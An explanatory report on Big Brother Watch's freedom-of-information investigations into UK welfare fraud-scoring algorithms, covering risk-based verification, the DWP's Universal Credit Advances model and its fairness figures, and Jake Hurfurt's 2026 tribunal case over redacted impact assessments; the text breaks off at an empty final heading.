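# Big Brother Watch's investigations team and the work of Jake Hurfurt

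## Who are Big Brother Watch's investigators, and how do they work?

Big Brother Watch is a British civil liberties group that campaigns against state and corporate surveillance. Matthew Elliott, a political strategist, founded it in 2009. Silkie Carlo, who came from the human rights organisation Liberty, has directed it since January 2018. The group describes itself as a non-partisan, non-profit group of campaigners and researchers who work through Parliament, the media and, if necessary, the courts. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat peer, chairs its cross-party board, which also includes Sir David Davis, a Conservative MP; Al Ghaff, a communications specialist; and Julianne Morrison, a barrister whose practice includes data protection and freedom of information.

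Big Brother Watch's *Funding* says that the group is "largely dependent" on public donations and employs nobody for fundraising, administration, human resources or operations. Grants pay for particular projects. 360Giving's *Big Brother Watch* page, which gathers data that funders publish, lists four grants from the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust between 2019 and 2024, worth £272,103 in all. The last was for £69,678 over one year, and the trust's *Big Brother Watch* (2024) notice says it was for a campaign to change the law on facial recognition and workplace surveillance.

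The work on welfare algorithms had a different backer, the Open Society Foundations, the philanthropic network founded by George Soros. According to Big Brother Watch's *Open Society Foundation Funding*, the group applied to the network's Information and Digital Rights Programme for money to investigate hidden algorithms in the benefits system, and the project led to the 2021 report *Poverty Panopticon*. The group says that funders cannot set its policies or direct its work, and that it would refuse money from any who tried. In the same statement, it follows the report's conclusions with plans for further campaigning and legal action.

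So the rule protects the research from donors' influence, but it does not separate the research from the campaign. Liberty has tried to separate the two, and Liberty Investigates' *Who funds us?* describes an editorially independent team of journalists inside the parent organisation. Big Brother Watch says every member of its staff works directly on campaigning. This is a reason to read the documents it obtains separately from its commentary on them, though not a reason to doubt the documents themselves.

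Big Brother Watch's staff page, *Our team*, listed seven staff in June 2026. Only Jake Hurfurt, Head of Research and Investigations, had an investigations title. The others were Carlo, two legal and policy officers, a head of advocacy and two people in digital communications. About five volunteers at a time help with both investigations and campaigns.

Before joining Big Brother Watch, Hurfurt spent three years as a news reporter for the Daily Mail and the Mail on Sunday, according to the transcript of an August 2025 event on government algorithms. The event was held by mySociety, which runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website for sending information requests and reading other people's. The staff page mentions two of his newspaper stories, one about Theresa May's dinner with the wife of a Russian oligarch and the other about pandemic contracts for protective equipment worth millions of pounds. By August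 2025 he had worked on automated decisions for five years.

The group credits him with revealing that ministers lobbied independent regulators on behalf of private surveillance companies, a story that involved Facewatch, which sells facial recognition to shops, and with finding a decades-old secret Home Office order to install facial recognition cameras at airports. It says some of his findings came up at Prime Minister's Questions or led to calls for parliamentary inquiries. Bradford Literature Festival's June 2025 biography, *Jake Hurfurt (Big Brother Watch)*, gives much the same list in nearly the same words, so it adds no independent confirmation.

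### How a freedom-of-information request proceeds

Much of this work begins with a freedom-of-information (FOI) request, which uses the Freedom of Information Act 2000 to ask a public authority for information it holds. Requesters need not be British or live in Britain, and their identity and motives generally make no difference, so a campaign group has the same right as anyone else. For most of the period, the regulator was the Information Commissioner, whose office is known as the ICO. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

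A contested request goes through these steps:

1. The requester writes to the authority, which has 20 working days to answer. If the authority needs longer to weigh the public interest in a complex case, it can extend the deadline. The ICO's view is that the extension should not exceed another 20 working days.
2. A requester who disagrees with the answer asks the authority for an internal review. The ICO, in *What to do if you are dissatisfied with the response*, advises asking within 40 working days, because the authority may refuse a later request. The review should usually take no more than 20 working days.
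3. If the review changes nothing, the requester complains to the regulator, within six weeks of the final response. Someone who has skipped the review will usually have to go back and ask for one, according to the ICO. If the authority never answered at all, the requester need only have chased it after 20 working days.
4. The regulator issues a decision notice. A requester who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator's decisions.

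If an authority takes the full extension and then the usual time for a review, it uses 60 working days, or about three months, before the case reaches the regulator.

Newham Council's *Responding to your request* lists practical reasons for refusing a request: a cost above £450, information the council does not hold, and vexatious or repeated requests. The harder disputes concern exemptions, the grounds in the Act for withholding information. Some exemptions are absolute, and an authority that can show one applies need not release the information. Others are qualified, and for these the ICO's *The public interest test* sets out two stages. The authority first decides whether the exemption covers the information. It then weighs the public interest in keeping the exemption against the public interest in disclosure, and must release the information unless the first is greater.

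Two qualified exemptions often come up in work on algorithms. Section 31 covers harm to law enforcement, which for a benefits department means catching fraud. Section 43 covers harm to commercial interests, usually those of the company that sold the software. Both can apply to a fraud detection tool bought from a company, and a July 2025 ruling made it easier to withhold information when they do. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court backs cumulative approach under freedom of information regime* reports that the court ruled by three to two that authorities should add together the public interests behind all the qualified exemptions that apply. Suppose, for illustration, that disclosure has a weight of 5, while law enforcement and commercial confidentiality have a weight of 3 each. Neither exemption outweighs disclosure alone, but their combined weight is 6, so the authority can withhold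 the document.

The authority, the regulator and the tribunal all judge the balance as it stood when the authority first had to decide, a rule the Upper Tribunal set in *Montague* in 2022. An investigator whose argument has grown stronger since the refusal may therefore do better to send a new request than to contest the refusal.

Morgan Currie, who studies data and society at the University of Edinburgh, and her colleague Alli Spring collected 51 freedom of information requests about automation and benefit fraud from WhatDoTheyKnow. All were sent to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of Britain's benefits system. Currie told the mySociety event that seven succeeded in full and 24 in part. The DWP refused 16, mostly under section 31, and in four cases said it did not have the information. These proportions may not hold for requests in general, because people chose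 to make these requests on a public website and many were prompted by the DWP's annual accounts.

Hurfurt's own ranking is based more on impressions. He named the Home Office, the DWP and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as the worst to deal with, and the Ministry of Defence, to his surprise, as the best. He thought Bristol was the most open council, though not flawless.

### Why investigators ask first for the impact assessment

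In a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), an organisation sets out the risks that a high-risk use of personal data poses to people and how it will reduce them. According to the ICO's *Data Protection Impact Assessments (DPIAs)*, the document must describe the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and identify the risks to individuals and the measures against them. The regulator also expects a DPIA to map the data flows between the organisations, people and systems involved (*Risks and data protection impact assessments*). When police process data for law enforcement, the DPIA must also show how the force complies with the part of the Data Protection Act that governs such work, according to the ICO's *Data protection impact assessments*.

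This makes a DPIA a sensible first request. The law requires one for any use of personal data likely to put people at high risk, so the authority should have it on file. If the authority admitted that it had none, that would itself be a finding. A complete DPIA also gives outsiders details they can use in their next request, such as the name of a supplier or dataset.

In all but one of the cases Currie studied, the DWP released DPIAs only after the requester had complained to the ICO. People who asked for the same documents and did not complain did not receive them. Some of the released copies were so heavily redacted that little more than the system's name was legible. In 2018 and for a year or two afterwards, the department had released lightly redacted DPIAs on data matching, and Currie dates the change to about 2020. She suspects that critical publicity made officials nervous, and Hurfurt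 also lists bad press first among his reasons for the change. The timing fits only loosely, since the criticism Currie had in mind dates from 2018. If they are right, each successful exposé makes it harder to get the next set of documents.

### Putting partial answers together

Hurfurt gets around redaction by sending the same request to many authorities, so that their partial answers combine into a fuller picture. This is one form of mosaic request; the other reuses earlier releases. He used the first form to investigate risk-based verification, software that councils used to score benefit applicants as low, medium or high risk and so decide how much evidence each had to provide. A company called Xantura supplied much of the software. He asked a few dozen councils for their papers on the system, and they "all gave me slightly different ones".

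Currie and Spring used the second form, reading other people's requests in chronological order along with the official reports and news stories the requesters cited. They could do this because WhatDoTheyKnow publishes each reply automatically, as the ICO's *Request information from us* notes.

The mosaic has a weakness that its users seldom discuss. Councils may have bought different versions of a product, set it up differently, or written their papers years apart, so a composite drawn from thirty sets of documents can be accurate in every part and still describe a system that no council ran. It is most reliable on what the councils had in common. An investigator who wants to say what happened in a particular town still needs that town's papers.

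Procurement notices, which public bodies publish when they buy goods or services, provide a lead earlier and take less work. Hurfurt told the event that central government can often build its own tools, but councils and police forces mostly buy theirs, and that he had recently seen notices from police forces acquiring facial recognition. A notice can show that a purchase is under way and provide the wording for an FOI request. The request then tends to meet the section 43 exemption. Hurfurt objects to how authorities use the exemption, but he accepts that it is legitimate and that bankrupting a company by exposing its trade secrets would probably not serve the public interest. He would rather change the rules on buying AI so that suppliers cannot use commercial confidentiality to avoid scrutiny.

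FOI requests generally cannot be used to obtain information about named individuals, because a release under the Act is in effect a release to the whole world. Individuals can instead make a subject access request, under data protection law, for the data that an organisation holds about them. A campaign group that wants to know whether officials kept files on particular people therefore has to persuade those people to make requests and share the results. Big Brother Watch did this for *Ministry of Truth*, its 2023 report on government monitoring of online speech. *Ministry of Truth* also drew on a military whistleblower. A whistleblower can describe practices that nobody wrote down, but the account is harder for readers to check than a released document.

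Publication usually involves the press. Hurfurt's findings regularly become newspaper stories, according to the staff page, and Carlo writes for national papers. Liberty's unit works in a similar way. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) has a joint byline with a reporter from The Times and includes Preston Council's explanation of why it uses the cameras. Newspapers bring readers, and a reporter will normally ask the authority to respond before printing the claims, which puts its answer on the record.

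### Lighthouse Reports and the three tiers

Hurfurt calls some of his requests "fishing expeditions". Gabriel Geiger, who investigates algorithms for the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports, advised the same audience against fishing, because a broad request gives a government many ways to avoid answering. Geiger's team first asks the press office a few mild questions: what AI software the authority uses, what it is called, what data goes into it, and whether a private company is involved. The team then sends formal requests in three tiers.

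The first tier is routine paperwork that ought to exist for any large IT project, such as DPIAs, human rights assessments, tenders, contracts and the codebook for the underlying database. The second, which agencies are more likely to resist releasing, covers caseworkers' manuals, the full list of variables and their weights, and evaluations of the model's performance. The third is the source code, the training data and the model itself. An agency asked for all of this in one letter will often "freak out", in Geiger's words, and release nothing. Asking in stages lets the team make each request more specific than the last, and if the later ones fail, it still has enough for a first story.

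The approach suits Britain, where the limit for replies is about a month, better than the Netherlands, where replies commonly take six months and three rounds could last a year and a half. British requesters can also ask open questions, such as what a piece of software is called, whereas Dutch law requires requesters to ask for a specific document.

Lighthouse Reports got its best-known result at the third tier. After a year and a half of requests to the city of Rotterdam, it obtained the code of a system that predicted which welfare recipients were committing fraud. Because it had the code, the team could run its own tests on the system, and it found that the system discriminated against people with migration backgrounds, women, parents and people on lower incomes.

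Most of the papers Hurfurt described at the event were first-tier. A contract and a DPIA can show that a council bought a scoring tool, what it wanted the tool for, and which safeguards it promised. Sometimes the papers also expose a bad argument. Hurfurt checked Essex Police's equality assessment of its facial recognition software against the studies it cited, and found that one concerned another company's algorithm. But an organisation should write its DPIA before it starts using the system, so the DPIA can contain only expectations about how often the tool will flag the wrong people and who they will be. An investigator who wants to measure those errors needs performance tests from the second tier or the model from the third, and a council may have neither. Xantura did not give its council customers the full list of characteristics behind its scores, so an FOI request to a council could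 not produce that list.

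## What did the investigations find about welfare algorithms?

Big Brother Watch spent nine months researching *Poverty Panopticon*, according to its *How surveillance within the welfare system is affecting Britain's poorest people* (2021). The group sent more than 2,000 FOI requests to over 400 local authorities, according to its press release of 20 July 2021, the day the report came out. Just over 300 bodies replied, according to BBC News' *Council algorithms mass profile millions, campaigners say*. About a quarter of those confirmed that they had used algorithms to assess benefit claims in the previous few years, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

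The report's three headline figures are estimates, and footnotes to the press release explain where they came from:

- **540,000 benefit applicants with fraud risk scores.** This is the number of housing benefit recipients in areas that used risk-based verification. The group thinks the true figure is higher, because it had little data on council tax support. But the software scored applications, and some recipients may have applied before their council bought it, so the figure could also be too high.
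- **1.6 million social tenants whose data went into predictions of missed rent.** The number comes from marketing materials for RentSense, a product of the company Mobysoft, which had a commercial reason to count generously.
- **More than 250,000 people in other predictive tools.** The group added the people Bristol Council was known to profile to the housing benefit claimants in six areas that used LIFT, a tool from the company Policy in Practice. It had no numbers for several other systems, so it treats the total as a minimum.

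The evidence about what data the tools used varied in strength. Two London councils used a Covid version of Xantura's OneView software, which was supposed to predict how badly the pandemic would affect residents and even whether they would break self-isolation rules. According to the press release, its data included details of people's sex lives and anger management. *It's the poorest in society who are being surveilled* (Williams, 2021) quotes a more cautious passage from the report, in which a proposal document from Shropshire Council suggested that case notes could yield such details. This proposal is evidence of what the software might take in, but does not establish what the London councils fed into it. The evidence on Hillingdon's Project AXIS, which assessed children's risk of future criminality, is more direct, because the council itself said that "no piece of information is too small"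 for the database.

### How risk-based verification worked

The DWP opened the way for risk-based verification with a circular to councils in 2011. Leeds City Council was one of the first to take it up, according to medConfidential (2020), which campaigns for medical privacy. Big Brother Watch's *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon* describes the process, which went roughly like this:

1. A resident applied for housing benefit or council tax support, and the council ran the details through software from a supplier such as Xantura or the credit reference agency TransUnion.
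2. The software measured how closely the application resembled earlier fraudulent claims. Xantura's factors included age, gender, number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, council tax band, sick pay, previous claims and a profile of the postcode.
3. The software gave each factor a weight that the supplier had chosen, added up the results and labelled the applicant low, medium or high risk.
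4. The council set its demands for evidence by the label. Low-risk applicants might only have to show copies of documents. Others had to produce originals, and could face follow-up calls and home visits.
5. A council officer who thought the label wrong could raise it but could not lower it. Even raising it was for "incredibly rare circumstances", Hurfurt told the mySociety event.

The DWP also aimed to label 25% of claims medium risk and 20% high risk. If it met those targets, it would rate 450 of every 1,000 applicants above low risk, whether five or a hundred of them were fraudsters. So the labels showed how applicants ranked against one another, and "high risk" did not mean that someone was likely to be committing fraud.

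Councils released slightly different papers, which let Hurfurt work out part of Xantura's method, including some of the applicant profiles behind its risk labels. Low-risk applicants were more likely to be single men under 25 with no work and little capital. Medium-risk applicants were typically couples aged 45 to 64 with young children, and high-risk applicants were typically couples aged 35 to 54, many of them out of work or working part-time. These profiles support the group's claim that the scores differed by age and family situation. They fit less well with its suggestion that the algorithms could be discriminating against "Britain's poor", since some of the poorest applicants were rated low-risk.

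The evidence on ethnicity is suggestive but incomplete. The postcode profiles came from the Office for National Statistics and had names such as "Ethnicity Central" and "Multicultural Metropolitan", so they carried information about ethnic background. But because the weights were secret, the papers do not show whether living in such an area raised or lowered a score.

Councils did not know the weights either, and Xantura kept the full list of factors from them as a trade secret. Hurfurt argues that councils therefore could not meet the public sector equality duty. This duty requires public bodies to consider equality when they make decisions, and they cannot hand it over to a supplier. A council could have checked its results without seeing the formula, for instance by comparing the labels given to men and women. But the group found that councils rarely carried out privacy or equality assessments.

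Few applicants knew about the scores. One woman discovered through a subject access request that Brent Council had labelled her medium risk. An assessor had once gone through every entry in her bank statements with her. She said the interview "made me feel like a criminal" and wondered whether the score had prompted it. Her records confirm the label, but not that it led to the interview.

### What councils replied, and why the tool declined

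The Local Government Association, which represents English councils, replied that councils only use data "to inform decisions and not to make decisions". COSLA, its Scottish counterpart, said councils comply with the law on data confidentiality. Xantura said in papers it gave councils that its method was commercially sensitive. Hurfurt says the company assured councils that all was well.

The association's reply matters because data protection law at the time restricted decisions that were solely automated and had legal or similarly significant effects. As Ropes & Gray explain, an organisation could make such decisions only if a contract required it, the law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. Councils argued that the rule did not cover their decisions because an officer was involved. Hurfurt, who stresses that he is not a lawyer, thinks an applicant who challenged this in court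 would have won. The ban on lowering scores supports his view, because an officer who can only accept or raise a score is a weak check on the software. But the applicant would also have had to show that a demand for more evidence affected them significantly enough, since the score did not decide who got the benefit.

Big Brother Watch complained to the Information Commissioner and asked for an "urgent inquiry". By then, Williams reported, the number of councils scoring claimants for fraud had already fallen from around 80 to 50 in four years. One council found that the software had "yet to realise most of its predicted financial efficiencies". Universal Credit, which the DWP runs itself, had also given councils less reason to buy it. By August 2025 Hurfurt described risk-based verification as mostly phased out.

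The third reason he saw for the decline was that the DWP had begun to do the scoring itself. Under the Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative, the department scores everyone on housing benefit, more than two million people, and sends councils the 400,000 cases it thinks are most likely to be wrong. Councils have had to take part since 2022. They ask each of these claimants for documents, usually within a month, and can suspend the benefit of anyone who does not reply.

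In the DWP's pilot, 68% of high-risk claims involved an overpayment. In practice, only 34% of reviews have led to a change in payment. Big Brother Watch calculates that almost 380,000 people who were receiving the right amount were reviewed in three years, about 200,000 more than the pilot would have predicted. The arithmetic is correct, since the figures imply about 576,000 reviews, and at the pilot's rate only about 184,000 of them would have found nothing wrong. The group accuses the DWP of overstating the hit rate, though an unrepresentative pilot would produce the same gap.

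### *Suspicion by Design* and the DWP's own systems

The group's second large report on welfare, *Suspicion by Design*, came out in early July 2025, with Hurfurt as lead author. It covers three DWP programmes: data matching, Targeted Case Review and the Advances model.

Data matching is the oldest method. Morgan Currie told the mySociety event that the DWP has compared its records with other datasets since at least 2010, looking for contradictions such as a different account of who lives in a household. A claimant can explain a specific discrepancy like this if someone tells them what it is, but it is much harder to answer a machine-learning model that flags people because they resemble past fraudsters.

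Targeted Case Review checks whether existing Universal Credit claims are correct. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, automation helps select the claims, and the DWP expects to review more than two million people by the end of the decade. One man told the group that the demands for evidence put him under "psychological strain" and that the lack of explanation made it worse. This is a single case, so it cannot show how common the experience is.

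The strongest evidence in the report concerns the Advances model, and Big Brother Watch did not find all of it. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used FOI to obtain the first fairness analysis of the model, an 11-page document, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Guardian then publicised it. Currie and Spring gathered other releases from WhatDoTheyKnow. Big Brother Watch obtained internal DWP documents on the model, including a DPIA that it fought for at a tribunal. The DWP published the most detailed figures in a full fairness assessment on 17 July 2025, shortly after *Suspicion by Design* appeared.

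### How the Advances model scores a request

An advance is a loan to support a new claimant until the first Universal Credit payment, and it can be as large as that payment. The DWP used to see claimants in person before paying an advance. After it moved applications online, it identified 97,780 suspected frauds by the end of 2019. The DWP's impact assessment for the model quotes an estimate from the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, that these might have cost between £98 million and £147 million, at £1,000 to £1,500 per advance.

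DWP began using the model in 2021–22. Its developers trained it on past claimants' data and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. According to DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the Universal Credit system sends the claim data for each new request to the model, which returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. If the model classes the request as high risk, a member of staff looks at the available information and approves or declines the request. A claimant who is turned down can apply again.

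Staff do not see the score and do not know that the model sent them the case. The DWP also mixes in a control group, so staff cannot assume every case is suspicious. These safeguards are better than anything in risk-based verification, where the label determined what the officer had to ask for.

The DWP says the model is about three times better at finding fraud than the control group (2.9 times in the detailed figures). The control group combines random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that meant half of each, the model could be at most twice as good, because half of the control group would also be high-risk requests. The 2.9 figure makes sense only if the DWP sampled both kinds at the same rate, or adjusted for the difference, so that the control group resembled requests in general.

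Even then, the multiple does not measure how often the model is right. If 2% of all requests were fraudulent, a model 2.9 times better than chance would be right for roughly 6% of the people it flagged. The DWP withholds the number of requests it flags, so outsiders cannot work out the real share.

### What the fairness analyses found

The DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers April 2024 to March 2025 and compares groups using two ratios. The referral ratio shows how often the model flagged a group's requests relative to a comparison group. The accuracy ratio shows how often those flags were correct, relative to the same comparison group. The DWP counts a flag as correct if staff then refused to pay, so any mistakes by staff affect the accuracy ratio.

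| Group | Comparison group | Referral ratio | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

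The result for people over 66 is striking but is based on only 0.1% of the data, because few people of that age can claim Universal Credit. The result for those aged 55 to 65 is more troubling, because the model flagged them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those flags were correct little more than half as often. The DWP concedes that for these older groups "the model is not working as effectively as we would expect".

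The model was about as accurate for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, and the small difference was not statistically significant. But it flagged requests from non-UK nationals more often, so a larger share of them would be wrongly checked. Suppose it flags 10 of every 1,000 requests from UK nationals and two of those flags are correct, so eight innocent people face a check. At the published ratios, it would flag about 23 of every 1,000 requests from non-UK nationals and four or five of those flags would be correct, so about 18 innocent people would face a check.

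Big Brother Watch's press release lists relationship status and illness among the disparities without giving their direction. In 2024–25 the model flagged people who reported an illness much less often than others, though a reader of the release might assume the opposite. The DWP calls the results for illness and couples "good" because both ratios point in the same direction, which is a lenient test. A flag on a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a flag on a single person, so the model is poor at identifying which couples are fraudulent.

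The analysis also leaves large gaps. Age was the only legally protected characteristic the DWP tested. It could not test others, including race, sex and disability, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered its optional equality questions. The department warns against using illness or couple status as stand-ins for disability or marriage, as Big Brother Watch does. The human rights group Amnesty International told MPs that the DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

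### What the model saves

In December 2025 the department's top official gave figures for the model's results for the first time. Over three years, the model had led staff to reject around 7,000 requests and had directly saved less than £5 million (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). That is about 2,300 rejections and at most £1.7 million a year. The DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, and the yearly rejections equal less than 0.2% of that number (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

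The percentage does not measure the model's error rate or the share of fraud it catches. A perfect model would produce the same number if only 0.2% of requests were fraudulent. The two totals also do not quite cover the same requests, because the 1.4 million leaves out refused requests and may include some that the model never scored. Big Brother Watch says the model scored around a million people, which would put the share nearer 0.23%. The percentage also leaves out any fraud deterred by the prospect of a check.

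The figures show that the model's direct contribution is small compared with the problem that justified it. The DWP says the model "contributed to more than halving" advances fraud. The department's estimate of this fraud fell from between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22 to between nothing and £60 million by 2024–25. Schofield credits most of the prevention to the department's controls as a whole, and says the DWP has no random checks that would measure advances fraud precisely.

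It is unknown whether the model saves more than it costs. The DWP did not answer when Trendall's sister publication PublicTechnology asked. The department was spending about £70 million over three years on advanced analytics, but that covers much more than this model. Saving £1.7 million a year could still be worthwhile if the model is cheap to run. But Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project is right to question whether the tool is proportionate given such modest savings, because the DWP had used the scale of fraud to justify it.

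### Do the disparities amount to unlawful discrimination?

The DWP responded to *Suspicion by Design* by saying that its staff make all decisions on entitlement and payment and "look at all available evidence", according to Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny*. This answers the charge that a machine refuses people money, but not the complaint about who gets checked, because the model selects those people before any member of staff is involved. The department's better argument is that the check places little burden on innocent people. Half of those whom the model flagged and staff then approved had their money within a day, while requests that no fraud control had flagged typically went through on the same day.

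A statistical disparity is not unlawful in itself. Under the Equality Act 2010, indirect discrimination occurs when a practice that applies to everyone puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot show that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, also suggests challenges under human rights law and the public sector equality duty.

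Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, so a case would probably depend on whether the flagging puts a group at a disadvantage and whether it is proportionate. Claimants aged 55 to 65 seem to have the stronger argument, because the DWP would have to justify flagging them much more often even though those flags are much less accurate. The DWP would reply to non-UK nationals that its flags on them are as accurate as those on anyone else. In its analysis, the DWP also treats nationality as if it were not a protected characteristic, which is hard to reconcile with the Equality Act because the Act defines race to include nationality. The short delay would help the DWP justify the flagging in either case, though the small savings would make that harder.

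The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens who stayed in Britain after Brexit, closed its inquiry into the model in August 2026 and took no action. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) states that the IMA was satisfied that nationality "is not a risk factor" and that the safeguards were effective. The IMA had seen classified information that campaigners have not, which gives its view some weight. But a model can flag foreign nationals more often without using nationality if it relies on details that tend to correlate with nationality. The referral ratio of 2.27 suggests that something like this is happening, although that figure covers all non-UK nationals and the IMA was concerned only with Europeans.

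### Where the model stands in late 2026

The DWP promised in July 2025 to retrain the model and then repeat the fairness analysis. The model was still in use in April 2026, and Trendall understood that an "effectiveness assessment" later in the year would include details of the retraining. The department wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about that assessment on 10 July, and the committee published DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) on 3 September.

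In October the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and what the results were for different groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", so Spencer got no figures. That reply is consistent with the Advances model, which sends requests to staff for review before payment.

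The DWP has also tested models for other parts of Universal Credit. Big Brother Watch says the department has "rolled out" models that look for undeclared savings, wrong housing costs and undisclosed partners. But in 2025 a minister said the Advances model was the only machine-learning model "deployed at scale in live service", according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. The National Audit Office had described the others as pilots.

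IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the DWP was testing an AI model to choose claims for Targeted Case Review. The department again says that staff will make all the decisions. But mistakes by this model could harm innocent people more than wrong flags from the Advances model, which typically delay a loan by a day. People wrongly flagged for review would face demands for documents about a benefit they already live on.

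## How far has information law opened these systems to view?

On 5 April 2022 Jake Hurfurt asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for its current data protection impact assessments on any profiling, machine learning or artificial intelligence in the Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, which uses data to look for benefit fraud and error. The First-tier Tribunal dismissed his appeal on 3 March 2026. By then the DWP had released much of what it had first withheld. Lottie Winson of Local Government Lawyer described the case as one of the first to test a major department's use of AI under freedom of information law.

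### From the request to the ruling

The DWP replied on 5 May 2022 that it held the documents but would not release them, according to the First-tier Tribunal's *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026). The department relied on section 31, the law enforcement exemption. It argued that a fraudster could learn how its systems worked from the DPIAs, which described the data it used and how it interpreted its models. An internal review upheld the refusal.

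Hurfurt complained to the Information Commissioner. A caseworker visited the DWP, read the documents and discussed how to redact them. On 20 February 2023, the department released redacted copies of five DPIAs. Three weeks later, the ICO's notice, *Department for Work and Pensions* (2023), found that the DWP had broken the time limit but could withhold the rest.

Hurfurt appealed, and the DWP joined the case as a respondent alongside the Commissioner. At the two-day hearing in May 2024, he represented himself, while each respondent had a barrister. He accepted that the DWP could keep some details secret, such as those on cyber security, and disputed only the extent of the redactions. Because he could not see the disputed text, he had to argue from inference and general principle.

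The tribunal heard part of the evidence in a closed session without Hurfurt, who had suggested topics for questioning and later received a summary. The Commissioner's barrister asked a DWP witness, its former head of advanced analytics, about redactions to the risks listed for each project. The witness agreed that risks to the department's systems differ from risks to the rights of the people whose data it holds. The next morning the DWP offered to release more about data protection risks. It disclosed the risk scores in all five DPIAs and some more of the text in three of them. Most of DPIA 1300, which covers the Advances model, is now public.

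### Why the DWP could withhold the rest

Section 31 applies if disclosure would harm the prevention or detection of crime, or would be likely to. The tribunal used an established three-step test:

1. The alleged harm must concern the interest that the exemption protects, in this case preventing or detecting crime.
2. Disclosure must be capable of causing that harm, and the harm must be "real, actual or of substance".
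3. There must be a real and significant risk that the harm will occur.

The ruling is not quite consistent about the third step. At one point the tribunal requires harm to be more probable than not, even under the "would be likely" limb, but when it applies the test it asks only for a real and significant risk. It reached these conclusions about the withheld text:

| Withheld text | How criminals might use it | Would disclosure cause harm? |
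|---|---|---|
| Cyber security measures | To evade them | Would |
| Names of staff | To target individuals | Would be likely to |
| Names of teams | To make phishing messages convincing | Would be likely to |
| What each team does | To avoid its checks | Would |
| Explanations of projects | To move to benefits under less scrutiny | Would be likely to |
| Risk assessments | To combine them with other information | Would be likely to |
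| How data sharing works | To time or target a fraud | Would |

The public evidence for these conclusions was thin. The DWP produced press reports on two groups of convicted fraudsters, one of which had made £53.9 million in false claims. The tribunal noted that neither report suggested the criminals had used DWP data or knowledge of how the department processed it. Another DWP witness said that criminals shared information for use in fraud, but did not know whether this included unpublished details of DWP systems. The tribunal also did not give the department's opinion significant weight. It relied partly on what it called common sense, comparing fraudsters to a thief who avoids areas with CCTV. It also had closed evidence, which outsiders cannot assess.

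The DWP had a stronger argument that separate disclosures can reveal more when combined. The date of a DPIA reveals nothing alone, for instance, but together with the project's subject it may indicate which software is in use. The tribunal accepted that criminals could use this mosaic method, and saw no reason to assume that they would use only lawful sources. But the DWP kept no register of its FOI disclosures, and a register would have helped it judge what each new disclosure added. The tribunal rejected the DWP's argument that one release would invite more requests, because the department could assess those when they arrived.

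### What went each way on the public interest

The tribunal judged the public interest as it stood on 5 May 2022, the date of the refusal. It gave weight to protecting the benefits system from fraud and maintaining the DWP's data-sharing arrangements. It distinguished benefit fraud, whose cost all taxpayers share, from data theft, whose victims bear much of the loss themselves. It also gave some credit to existing oversight by the Information Commissioner and the National Audit Office.

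Hurfurt won several points. The tribunal recognised a public interest in understanding the government's use of AI and the risk of bias. It found that the DWP's privacy notice, the Personal Information Charter, was inadequate, and held that this strengthened the case for disclosure. It also rejected the DWP's claim that officials would write less candid DPIAs if they expected to publish them.

The tribunal was even more critical of the DPIAs themselves. It thought much of their content did not belong there, and that they confused risks to people's data with risks to the department's systems. These flaws helped the DWP, because separating the two kinds of risk would have left "meaningless" text. A department may therefore find it easier to keep its DPIAs secret if they are muddled.

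Hurfurt's case suffered most from the finding that the majority of the redacted text was not about AI, automated decisions or bias. If so, full disclosure would have added little to what the public knew about discrimination. The tribunal also observed that the DWP did not process data "with reference to protected characteristics". That offers limited reassurance, since the DWP's 2025 fairness assessment found that the Advances model flagged older claimants far more often than others. The assessment came too late to affect the tribunal's decision, which weighed the public interest as it stood in 2022.

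In July 2025 Big Brother Watch said that the DWP "went to court" to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret. Hurfurt brought the case, and the department contested it. He also told the mySociety event that the DWP had raised "national security arguments". The open ruling concerns only the crime exemption, but it mentions national security as the usual field in which tribunals defer to an authority's expertise. He may have meant the argument about deference, on which the tribunal sided with him.

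The tribunal said its decision set no precedent for future requests, so Hurfurt could ask again. A losing party can also seek permission to appeal to the Upper Tribunal, but only on a point of law.

### Who gets the documents?

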